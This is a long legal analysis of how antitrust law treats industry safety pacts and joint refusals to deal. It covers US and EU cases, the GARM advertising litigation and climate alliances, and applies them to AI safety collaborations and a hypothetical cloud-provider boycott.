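The best support for the argument from buyers' ignorance is the Supreme Court's 1999 ruling on the California Dental Association, whose code restricted advertisements of low prices. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, quotes the Court's reasoning that patients know much less than dentists and have trouble judging the quality of their work. A filling may fail because the dentist was careless or because the patient bit on a walnut. Restrictions on misleading advertisements might therefore help competition, so the Court held that their effects had to be examined fully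 before they could be condemned. The association won when the case went back to the appeals court.

The rulings on the California and Indiana dentists are hard to reconcile completely, since both groups limited what their customers could learn. But the California dentists said they were keeping misleading claims away from patients, while the Indiana dentists withheld accurate images that insurers had asked for. A safety pact that publishes its test results would be closer to the California case in this respect, because it would give buyers information they lack.

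Another possible defence is that the refusal is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that supports a larger, legitimate arrangement. In an English case from 1711, a man who had sold his bakery promised the buyer that he would not compete nearby for a limited time. The court enforced the promise because nobody would pay much for a bakery if the seller could open another one across the street.

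In the engineers' case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that lower courts had accepted some restraints related to product safety, provided they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. It cited a case in which a maker of professional hair products had stopped its dealers from reselling them to the general public. The same reasoning could apply to a safety pact if its members shared something that a careless member would endanger, such as a mutual insurance fund. The nuclear insurer's requirement that reactor owners belong to INPO fits this reasoning fairly well. An agreement among rivals only to stop supplying a target doesn't fit, because the refusal supports no larger arrangement.

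Justice Harry Blackmun thought the Court had left professions too little room to set ethical rules. He agreed that the engineers' ban was illegal, but pointed out that a medical association's minimum standard of competence may also reduce the number of doctors. If an ethical rule were legal only if it promoted competition, courts might have to strike down rules that a profession needs. Justice William Rehnquist joined his opinion, but the majority did not adopt it.

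### A professional ban on unsafe AI

O'Keefe used these cases to ask whether AI engineers could agree not to build unsafe systems. A provision in a profession's code of ethics might avoid the per se rule if a professional body issued it, it did not directly affect price or the level of output, and it corrected a market failure such as buyers' ignorance.

O'Keefe argues that a ban on unsafe AI could meet all three conditions. Courts already treat engineering as a learned profession, and a new or existing professional society could include the ban in its code. The ban would forbid a defective product without setting how much engineers produce. Engineers also know far more than their customers about whether a system is safe.

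Existing codes contain similar rules. The engineers' society that lost in 1978 still has a board that interprets its code. The board has told members not to write software that understates a power plant's pollution and not to remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money. Apart from the litigation over competitive bidding, O'Keefe knew of no antitrust case against an engineering ethics rule.

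O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason, and does not predict that a court would accept that argument or that the ban would survive the test. O'Keefe also warns that the benefits must reach the customers, so the risk that unsafe AI poses to everyone else would not count as the market failure.

That last limit is the hardest to overcome. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient toward AI safety agreements because catastrophic harm would fall largely on people outside any transaction. On O'Keefe's reading, the same fact weakens the legal defence. The engineers would do better to stress the harm an unsafe system could do to the business that bought it.

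The condition about output is doubtful too. O'Keefe distinguishes refusing to make one kind of product from agreeing to make less of everything, which lets producers raise the price. But a ban on the most powerful systems could keep a company's main future product off the market, and its customers might see little difference between the two. Engineers who own shares in their employers would also find it harder to claim they had no financial interest in the rule.

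O'Keefe's closest model is the AMA's code, because the appeals court held in 1983 that an ethical rule about scientific method was too novel and delicate for the per se rule. But the AMA then lost under the rule of reason. Engineers defending a professional ban could at least present their evidence, which the dressmakers could not do.

### Slovak banks and an unlicensed rival

European law starts from a similar position. In 2007 three Slovak banks closed the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech company that exchanged foreign currency for business customers, and agreed not to open new ones. Akcenta needed accounts to move its customers' money, and the three banks held 56% of the market for such accounts. The banks said that Akcenta had no Slovak licence and was therefore operating illegally.

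Slovakia's competition authority concluded that the banks had acted because Akcenta was cutting into their profits, and fined them about €10.2 million in total. According to the Antimonopoly Office of the Slovak Republic's *The European Court of Justice has ruled in the matter of prejudicial*, a court in Bratislava annulled the authority's decision, reasoning that a cartel against an illegal business could not be unlawful. The Slovak Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether Akcenta's legal position mattered.

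The banks could not justify their agreement by claiming that Akcenta was breaking the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An agreement intended to exclude a competitor is contrary to the competition rules* (2013) explains that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, so nobody had to prove its effects. Competition law protects the structure of the market as well as the individual competitor, and public authorities are responsible for enforcing the law. The banks should have taken their complaint about Akcenta to those authorities.

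The banks' story was also weak. According to the law firm Kinstellar, the competition authority argued that the banks had not objected to Akcenta's legal position until the authority began investigating them. A company that reports a danger to a regulator before refusing to deal will be more believable. But on the Court's reasoning, an earlier complaint would not have made the joint refusal lawful.

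### Europe's public-interest exception

The EU Court of Justice has accepted some private rules that restrict competition for a public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar association had banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court found that the ban limited competition, since a joint firm might have offered clients a wider service. But it held that the ban did not break the competition rules, because the bar could reasonably think it was necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect their clients' secrets.

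The Court applied the same approach to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Swimming's governing body had suspended two long-distance swimmers for testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, and the swimmers argued that the anti-doping rules restricted their freedom to compete for a living. The Court held that the rules served fair sport and athletes' health, and that the restrictions were acceptable as long as they went no further than necessary. A penalty that was too severe, or a test threshold that caught innocent athletes, could have broken competition law.

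Parties to many safety pacts would like to use this exception because it recognizes purposes other than competition. The Court narrowed it in *European Superleague* (2023). In 2021, twelve leading football clubs announced their own competition, and the sport's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, threatened to exclude participating clubs and players. The governing bodies could approve or block a new competition, but they had no clear and objective criteria for doing so.

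The Court held that rules of this kind had the object of restricting competition, and that the *Wouters* exception does not cover agreements with that object. The exception can still protect a rule, such as a doping ban, that restricts competition only as a side effect. An agreement to cut off a named competitor is much more likely to be found to have the object of restricting competition, as the Slovak banks' agreement was.

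### Proving the benefits under Article 101(3)

An agreement with the object of restricting competition can still qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3), but the companies have to prove that it meets all four conditions set out earlier. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, treat this exemption as a legitimate route for companies that want to cooperate on AI safety, but warn that a company that wrongly relies on it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

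The exemption has allowed competitors to take products off the market. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers with nearly the whole European market to stop making and importing the least efficient models. The Commission estimated that buyers would pay more for a machine but recover the difference from lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the added cost.

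Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers had less success with a plan to stop selling the most cheaply reared chicken by 2020. The Dutch competition authority asked shoppers how much they would pay for the improvements in animal welfare and the environment. It counted the chickens' interest only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it. Shoppers would pay €0.82 a kilogram, but the improvements would cost €1.46, so the authority concluded in 2015 that the plan would leave shoppers worse off.

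The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors added a chapter on sustainability. They cover goals such as reducing pollution and protecting human rights, and the list is open enough that some safety rules might qualify. Benefits to the wider public can count, but only if the people who benefit largely overlap with the buyers. The guidelines give the example of drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air.

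Companies can usually agree on a common sustainability standard without breaking the rules if they meet six conditions:

- Any interested competitor can take part in developing the standard.
- The companies do not force outsiders to comply with it.
- Each member may adopt a stricter standard.
- The members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires.
- Outsiders can adopt the standard later on fair terms.
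- The standard does not raise prices or lower quality significantly, or else the members have no more than 20% of any market it affects.

A pact that meets all six would give its members little power to punish other firms. The guidelines let companies share a database of suppliers with poor practices, as long as each company remains free to buy from those suppliers. But an agreement to pressure other firms into dropping products that don't meet the standard counts as a restriction by object. The soy traders' shared list might therefore have been acceptable in Europe on its own, but their promise not to buy from the listed farms would have needed an exemption.

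Britain's competition authority published its own guidance in October 2023. It is more lenient towards agreements that fight climate change, letting companies count the benefits to everyone in the country, but it does not extend this treatment to safety in general.

### When rivals agree to hold safety back

Courts and regulators also have a practical reason to distrust safety as a defence. Companies have used the same kinds of meetings and agreements to make their products dirtier or more dangerous than they would have been under competition.

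In January 1969 the U.S. Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing smog-reducing equipment. They shared their patents and, according to the government, fitted new devices only on dates that suited all of them. In 1964 they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered a requirement for the 1966 models, and the carmakers found they could meet it with their own devices.

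The companies had presented their arrangement to the public as a cooperative effort to clean the air faster. They settled in October 1969 without admitting guilt. The court's decree barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents without royalties.

SawStop's safety system stops a table saw's blade within a few milliseconds when the blade touches skin. The company accused saw makers of refusing to buy the system, and alleged that the big manufacturers had agreed in 2001, around a trade association meeting, that none of them would adopt it. If one manufacturer had fitted the device, injured customers of the others could have argued in court that a safer saw was possible.

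In 2015 a federal appeals court revived the boycott claim, which a lower court had dismissed. The appeals court ended the case in 2018 because SawStop had sued too late, so no court decided whether the manufacturers had made the agreement. The alleged motive still suggests that an industry that fears lawsuits may prefer that nobody finds out how safe its product could be.

European regulators proved that German carmakers had made a similar agreement. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. They assured one another that none would clean the exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million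 in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission objected to only some of what the carmakers had discussed. It told them they could lawfully standardize the AdBlue filler neck, set quality standards for the fluid and develop software together. These forms of cooperation did not stop any company from building a cleaner car.

A genuine safety pact sets a minimum standard and leaves its members free to exceed it. The German carmakers set a maximum, and the American carmakers and saw manufacturers allegedly did the same by agreeing that nobody would move first. Secrecy is another warning sign, because members who want to deter breaches have to publish their rule. The German carmakers had no reason to tell customers that their cars could have been cleaner.

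A joint delay is harder to classify. If competitors agree not to release a product until they have all solved a safety problem, the agreement sets a minimum safety standard. It also removes any reward for the company that solves the problem first, much as the smog agreement allegedly did. A court would have more reason to believe the purpose was safety if each company could release its product as soon as it passed an independent test, without waiting for its rivals.

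## American cases against advertisers and climate alliances

A minimum standard can lead to an antitrust case even if it leaves everyone free to be stricter. In 2018 the largest advertising agencies in the United States agreed on kinds of content they considered unfit for any advertising. Elon Musk's company X later sued a group of advertisers over a boycott it linked to this standard, and lost. The FTC and eight states then charged the agencies over the same standard and won nearly everything they wanted without a trial.

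### The brand safety floor

Advertisers seldom choose the web pages where their ads appear. They hire agencies, which often buy the space through automated auctions. Advertisers don't want their ads next to content such as terrorist videos, so the agencies keep lists of sites and kinds of content to avoid, a practice the industry calls brand safety.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026), six agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Omnicom, Interpublic and Havas) formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau inside their trade association in April 2018. That September the bureau published a "brand safety floor", which described, for categories such as piracy and spam, the content that was "not appropriate for any advertising support". A separate framework graded other content as low, medium or high risk, and each advertiser decided how much risk to accept.

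The agencies needed help to spread their rule. One WPP participant compared the bureau to a police force with no laws to apply. In June 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, whose members buy advertising, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) lists Mars, Procter & Gamble and Unilever among its founders, and all six agency groups also joined. GARM issued its own version of the floor in September 2020. The agencies also wanted GARM to make platforms promise to keep ads away from anything below it.

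The floor described content but did not name sites, so somebody still had to decide which sites fell below it. In early 2022 Interpublic told its rivals that it was avoiding every outlet that had failed a review by NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, and Publicis said it could exclude such sites through its own global list. An agency could refuse to deal with a publisher without telling it, simply by no longer bidding for its ad space. The publisher would then sell less space or sell it for less.

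The six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion in American media billings in 2023, or 52%. A publisher below the floor could therefore still seek business from other agencies and from advertisers that bought directly. The FTC described no penalty for an agency that bought below the floor, and MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that the federation has repeatedly said its standards were voluntary. The floor was a much weaker way to enforce a norm than the soy pact, which covered far more of the trade and audited its members.

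The floor also became harder to apply fairly when GARM added misinformation in June 2022, an addition the agencies had discussed in July 2020 and put off. Deciding what is misleading often means taking a side in a political argument, whereas a satellite image can show whether someone cleared a field after 2008. The FTC alleges that GARM's leader had proposed the words "willfully misleading" so that the category would cover Breitbart, a conservative news site. The FTC also alleges that conservative publishers' advertising sales fell dramatically around this time, but it gives no figures, and some advertisers would have avoided those publishers without any shared standard.

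### Why X lost

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The company alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising there that November and December, and that dozens more cut their spending substantially. In August 2024 it sued the federation and several advertisers, including Mars and CVS, claiming billions of dollars in lost revenue. It later added other defendants, including Lego and Shell.

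The advertisers said they had each made their own decision. They explained that Musk had fired the employees who kept the site suitable for family brands, according to Scarcella's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*. One of X's own exhibits supported their account by showing that when an advertiser asked about Twitter, GARM's leader, Rob Rakowitz, suggested that it talk to the company and make its own decision, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*.

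On March 26, 2026, Judge Jane Boyle of the federal court in Dallas ruled that X could not win even if the advertisers had acted together, because it had not alleged an antitrust injury. Under the precedents she followed, such an injury requires harm to consumers, not just to a competitor. She compared X's allegations with two kinds of boycott that do cause such an injury.

In one kind of boycott, a company gets others to cut off its rival. Boyle discussed an earlier case about a large hospital that wanted a network to exclude a competing hospital so that the large hospital could charge more. Pinterest, one of the defendants, sells advertising space, as X does, and may have gained from X's losses. But X had not alleged that Pinterest or any other platform was behind the boycott, or that the advertisers had promised to move their business to such a platform.

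In the other kind, companies in the middle of a supply chain keep a supplier from reaching its customers, as the lumber retailers did with their list of wholesalers. GARM's members were X's customers, and by X's own account they had decided together not to buy. GARM did not buy advertising space from X and resell it, and its members did not try to stop X from selling to anyone else.

Boyle permanently dismissed the claims against most of the defendants. X's complaint already ran to 165 paragraphs, and she reasoned that X would have included better facts if it had any. She dismissed Ørsted and some foreign companies for lack of jurisdiction, which left X free to sue them elsewhere. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reports that Rumble, a video platform, lost a similar case against the federation, WPP and others, partly because it had sued in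 the wrong place.

Boyle's reasoning favors buyers' pacts, perhaps too much. Customers who agree not to buy can force a supplier to accept worse terms, even if none of them competes with it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that Boyle found no antitrust harm even if X had to cut its prices. In X's appeal, the law professor John Yun argued that this kind of agreement directly harms a trading partner (*Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, 2026). He cited the Supreme Court's rulings against the engineers, the trial lawyers and the Indiana dentists, none of whom had acted for a competitor of the customers they harmed.

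Yun's examples show that such agreements can be illegal. But the government brought all three cases, so the Court did not have to decide whether a private victim could sue.

### The case against the agencies

The FTC and the states filed their complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu on April 15, 2026. The alleged victims were the advertisers. Agencies compete for advertisers' business partly by keeping ads away from harmful sites at a reasonable cost. A longer exclusion list may protect a brand better, but it leaves fewer places to advertise. Before 2018, the agencies handled this tradeoff in different ways. Omnicom, for instance, had a scorecard that weighed each client's risk against the cost.

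Suppose a strict list raises the cost of reaching a thousand people from $10 to $11. An agency that imposed it alone would lose clients who don't mind the excluded sites. If all six large agencies impose it, no large agency will charge those clients $10, so none of the six loses business by being strict or has much reason to develop a better filter. The FTC's theory is that the agencies agreed on a common floor to remove this competitive pressure. The FTC relied on the Supreme Court's view in the engineers' case that competition improves safety and quality as well as price.

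The agencies' own documents helped the FTC. A vice president of their trade association had said publicly that agencies "have to put competition aside" on brand safety. In an October 2021 email to the agencies, GARM's leader quoted the film *Fight Club*, in which the club's first rule is not to talk about it.

Other evidence helped the FTC's case less. In late 2019 Publicis was preparing a brand safety guide to improve on WPP's, and one of its executives wanted to keep it from competitors. The FTC used this to show that agencies naturally compete over brand safety, but they were still competing more than a year after they had adopted the floor. Advertisers had also founded GARM, which makes them unusual victims. Some clients may well have preferred cheaper advertising to a shared standard, but no court examined how many did.

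WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled on the day of the complaint. Omnicom and Interpublic had accepted a similar order in September 2025 so they could merge. The FTC announced a settlement with Havas in July 2026, which put all six groups under orders. None of the April orders includes an admission of wrongdoing.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's media-buying business, lasts ten years. Its main terms are:

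- WPP may not agree with another agency to limit buying from a publisher because of its news or its political or social commentary.
- WPP may not use its own lists to steer clients' ads on the basis of political views, outside standards of journalism, or commitments to diversity.
- WPP may use such a list if a client expressly asks for one, but it may not offer that list to another client.
- WPP must pay for a monitor for five years and file yearly reports on its compliance.

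The second term restricts more than collusion. An agency may normally decide on its own to avoid a site, but it can give up that freedom in a settlement. WPP joined a shared standard and ended up less free to apply a standard on its own than if it had never joined.

### How both results can stand

| | X's lawsuit | The case against the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | The company that lost the business | The FTC and eight states |
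| Defendants | Advertisers and their federation | Advertising agencies |
| Market | Advertising space on social media | The service of buying advertising |
| Alleged victims | X | Advertisers |
| Result | Dismissal for lack of antitrust injury | Settlement without admission or trial |

X accused advertisers of breaking the law, while the FTC's case against the agencies treated advertisers as the victims. X had to show that it had suffered an antitrust injury, which the FTC does not have to do. The judge who approved the settlements did not decide whether the agencies had broken the law. Neither the orders nor Boyle's ruling therefore establishes whether the floor was legal.

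Firms in a safety pact can still face legal risk when the target's claim is weak, because their own customers may have a stronger claim if they would have chosen a lower standard given the option.

### Whether the enforcement was political

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, began investigating GARM in 2023. Techdirt accused Congress of using its power to silence GARM and called X's lawsuit a "shakedown". It argued that helping advertisers decide where to put their ads is itself free speech.

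Critics of the FTC can point to its treatment of Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on ads next to extremist posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the FTC's demand for the group's documents, finding that it was probably retaliation for the reporting. The FTC's decision to charge the ad agencies in April 2026 also rested on a single vote, because the only other commissioner had recused himself.

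FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson defended the case as ordinary competition policy. He said in the FTC announcement that the agreement had deprived advertisers of brand safety standards suited to their own needs and had distorted "the marketplace of ideas" by discriminating against speech.

The first half of Ferguson's answer is a conventional antitrust argument, and the agencies' documents partly support it. But the order fits the second half better. It bars WPP from making agreements with other agencies about political commentary, yet seems to leave WPP free to agree with them to avoid piracy sites, which were also below the floor. The FTC could reply that no client wants to advertise on piracy sites, so the agencies would never have competed over them, but that would not explain the order's terms about diversity. Lawyers at Proskauer noted that nothing in the complaint corresponded to these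 terms, and warned that companies in finance, insurance and technology could face similar cases.

### A promise not to start again

The House committee published a hostile report on GARM on July 10, 2024, and X sued the next month. The federation closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. When Boyle dismissed the case, GARM had been closed for more than 19 months.

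X appealed, but on July 29, 2026, X and the federation announced a settlement. X dropped its claims. The federation, which had won in court, agreed not to revive GARM or set up anything like it.

The federation was giving up little by then, because the large agencies were already under orders that would have kept them out of any new pact on news or politics. Continuing the case carried a small risk of a huge loss. If X had won its appeal and then proved $1 billion in damages, the court would have tripled the award to $3 billion, and even a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $150 million. Because the case ended this way, no appeals court reviewed Boyle's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

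### The insurers who left

Climate alliances in finance had the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2021 eight large insurers, including AXA, Allianz and Munich Re, founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance with United Nations support. Each member promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions connected with its insurance business to net zero by 2050 and to set its own interim targets. The alliance did not tell members to refuse any particular company, but a coal company could reasonably fear that most of the big insurers would drop it.

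Munich Re left the alliance on March 31, 2023, saying that insurers could do very little together without serious antitrust risk. Zurich followed within days. On May 15 the attorneys general of 23 American states wrote to members, warning that their commitments might break antitrust law and asking for documents. The letter seems to have sped up departures that had already begun, and by the end of the month six of the eight founders had left. In July the alliance stopped requiring members to publish targets, and in April 2024 the United Nations replaced it with a forum that required no such commitments. No court had ruled on whether the alliance was legal.

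A company can have good reason to leave a climate alliance even if it expects to win in court. Suppose membership is worth $1 million a year to an insurer, mostly through its reputation. If answering an investigation would cost $2 million and there is a 1% chance of a $300 million judgment, the expected legal cost is $5 million, so the insurer leaves. The states can raise that cost for every member by sending them all the same letter.

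Leaving an alliance limits a company's legal exposure, but the company can still be charged for what it did as a member. The FTC charged the advertising agencies 20 months after GARM had closed, partly on the ground that they could easily start again. The soy traders faced a similar decision about whether to leave, and they also had tax benefits to protect.

### The coal case

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers. The managers held large stakes in competing American coal companies on behalf of their clients. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states alleged that the three had jointly used these shares to make the companies produce less coal.

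This would be an output restriction rather than a refusal to deal, since the managers kept their shares. A coal company that cuts production alone loses sales to its competitors, but if they all cut back, the price of coal rises and an investor with shares in all of them can profit. The states cited two climate initiatives, Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, as evidence of an agreement. They described votes against coal company directors as a way of enforcing it.

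In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed. He accepted that the states had alleged enough facts to suggest an agreement, including that the managers joined a climate initiative around the same time and shared a "moral imperative" to fight climate change. He had not yet weighed any evidence, so the managers could still show that they had acted separately. But the ruling is a problem for any group of companies with a safety motive, because a plaintiff could cite their public statements of concern as evidence of an agreement.

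BlackRock left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, saying its membership had led to legal inquiries. The initiative suspended its work a few days later, more than six months before Kernodle's ruling.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting to breaking the law. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to press companies to cut their emissions or join organizations that require climate commitments. It also promised not to try to change a company's behavior by threatening to sell its shares. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) notes that Vanguard must help the states with documents and witnesses in their case against the other two defendants.

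BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case. Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported on November 2 that the court had narrowed the case but kept claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of electricity buyers in those states.

The next day, Democrats won the elections for attorney general in Texas and Iowa. *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case* (Koenig, 2026) reported that antitrust observers thought the change could end the lawsuit. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reported that the incoming Texas attorney general, Nathan Johnson, plans to review every case that his predecessor, Ken Paxton, brought. Nebraska, where Republicans kept the office, could try to continue without Texas. Even if every state dropped the case, Vanguard would still have to keep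 the promises it made in its settlement.

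## Agreements and exemptions that lower the legal risk

Most of the founding insurers left their climate alliance before any court had ruled on it. Firms that want to enforce a safety norm with less legal risk can make weaker commitments to each other or ask the government for protection.

Suppose a company rents computing power from cloud companies and sells software that runs factory machinery. The software fails and badly injures several workers, and the company hides the cause from its customers and the regulator. Six cloud companies of equal size, which together hold 90% of the market, learn what happened and want to stop serving the company. Two of the six sell competing software.

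The target makes $100 million a year and expects to save $40 million by hiding the accident. The cost of a one-year refusal depends on how many of the six take part, because those that stay can take over some of the lost business:

| Companies refusing | Coverage | Share of lost service the target can replace | Cost to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 90% | $1.5 million |
| Two | 30% | 80% | $6 million |
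| Three | 45% | 60% | $18 million |
| Four | 60% | 45% | $33 million |
| Five | 75% | 30% | $52.5 million |
| Six | 90% | 20% | $72 million |

With these numbers, the threat deters the target only if it expects at least five companies to refuse.

### What the companies can arrange themselves

A joint promise to refuse to deal with the target deters it most and has the least legal protection. If the six lost in court, they would owe three times the target's loss, which comes to $216 million for a one-year refusal, and the target could collect all of it from any one of them.

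The six could lower their legal risk by requiring customers to report any serious injury within ten days and letting engineers from outside the industry decide whether a customer had broken the rule. They could also allow appeals and restore service once the customer had filed an honest report and passed an inspection. These steps would make it harder to prove that the rule was a pretext for hurting a competitor, which matters because two of the six compete with the target. A reporting rule would also be easier to defend than most safety rules, because it gives factory owners information they would want before buying the software.

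The six cloud companies could instead each add a clause to their own customer contracts, without promising each other anything. The clause would let an independent auditor investigate a serious accident, and let the cloud company suspend a customer the auditor catches hiding one. Because the customer would have agreed to this in advance, the clause also protects the cloud company from a claim for breach of contract. But if the auditor recruited the six by assuring each that the others would sign, a court could infer an agreement, as one did with the Texas film distributors. Each company therefore needs a reason to want the clause even if its rivals do without it. The drawback is that a careless customer can look for a provider whose contract has no such clause.

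A voluntary standard carries even less legal risk. A standards body could publish the reporting rule and list the companies that follow it, while cloud companies remained free to serve those that don't. An unlisted company would lose only the business of those who cared about the list. The standards body would still have to keep that company's competitors out of its decisions, as the mechanical engineers' case showed.

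The six companies could also share evidence about the accident and then decide separately, as charterers do with tanker inspections. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define such a project narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information and keep their decisions independent. Here, the six could discuss what went wrong with the software but not whether they planned to drop the customer.

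They would give up less deterrence if each company had strong reasons of its own to refuse. If each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the target's expected loss is about $49 million, which is still enough to deter it. At 50%, the expected loss falls to about $21 million. Sharing facts therefore works best where a dangerous customer threatens the supplier itself, for example by exposing it to lawsuits.

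A company that acts alone has the most legal freedom. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court sided with a soap maker accused of refusing to supply dealers who sold below its suggested prices. It held that a company that is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse them. One of the cloud companies could therefore publish the reporting rule as its own policy, and the others could read it and adopt similar policies. The first company would lose this protection if it pressed the others to join, as the drug maker Parke, Davis did with its wholesalers. If no other company followed, its refusal would cost the target only $1.5 million.

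### Guidance and letters from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance on which agreements they are unlikely to challenge. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included a safety zone for groups with no more than 20% of any affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The zone did not cover agreements that are illegal per se.

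A group that small would rarely deter anyone. With 20% coverage, a refusal would cost the target in the example at most $20 million, even if the target could replace none of the lost service. The old safety zone generally gave more protection to groups of companies that could do less harm, which suits antitrust law but is of little use to a safety pact.

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. The Justice Department asked whether companies needed guidance on several subjects, including "conditional dealing with competitors". Such guidance could help firms that want to supply a rival only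 if it meets a safety norm. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on safety agreements in November.

The Justice Department is also considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to AI. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said so in September 2026, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The 2014 guidance covers technical facts, such as the signs of an attack. If the AI version were similarly limited, it could help the six exchange evidence about the software failure but would not let them agree on a response.

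Companies can also ask the Justice Department about a specific plan before carrying it out. In its reply, called a business review letter, the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In October 2014, for example, it told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a service for sharing reports of cyberattacks. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

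The six could submit the whole pact, including the refusal. A favorable letter would make a federal lawsuit unlikely without requiring them to weaken the pact. But the department can change its mind, and the target or a state can still sue. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that such reviews often take months, which is too long for an urgent danger. The agencies can work faster, though. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer questions about joint public health projects within seven days.

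### The law for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what private plaintiffs can win. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge the joint ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, rather than three times that amount. In some cases, a defendant that wins can recover its legal fees.

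Single damages could change whether a firm is willing to join. Suppose a cloud company thinks the six have a one-in-five chance of losing, and fears that it would have to pay the whole award itself. Its expected loss is about $43 million with triple damages and about $14 million with single damages. If the reputational benefit of joining were worth $20 million, the company would join only with single damages.

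However, the Act protects research and testing but not punishment. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes an exclusion for agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" how members market, distribute or provide their services. An agreement to stop providing cloud service seems to fall within this exclusion. The six could use the Act to test the failed software together, but they would lose its protection once they agreed to act on the results. The main protection also requires a contract, which makes the Act less useful to engineers who need to share findings in an emergency.

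In 2004 Congress extended the Act to standards bodies while they develop voluntary standards or use them to certify products. A body that published the accident-reporting rule could therefore limit the damages it might owe. But the extension doesn't cover the companies that take part in the body, so the six would still be liable for three times the loss if they used its standard as the basis for a boycott.

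### The cybersecurity exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting some cooperation from antitrust law altogether. It lets private companies share information about cyber threats and ways to defend against them, and help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. Just Security explains that companies were still unsure of their legal position after the agencies' 2014 guidance, partly because it did not protect them from private or state lawsuits, so Congress passed the act 20 months later.

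If an intruder had caused the software failure, the exemption would let the six tell each other how the attack worked and how to block it. It would not let them share evidence of an ordinary design fault. It also does not mention agreements to drop a customer, so the deterrent would still depend on each of them deciding separately whether to do so.

Congress also wrote the law to expire on September 30, 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks that autumn and has since depended on short extensions, so a company has to check that the exemption is in force before relying on it.

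### Agreements that the government sponsors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect joint action as well as shared information. The President, or an official acting for him, must first find a threat to national defense. The Act defines national defense broadly, to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials then bring the companies together, supervise their meetings and publish the agreement. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

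Companies that keep to a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act have a defense against antitrust claims, unless they acted with the purpose of violating antitrust law. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get scarce goods to those who needed them, not to cut anyone off.

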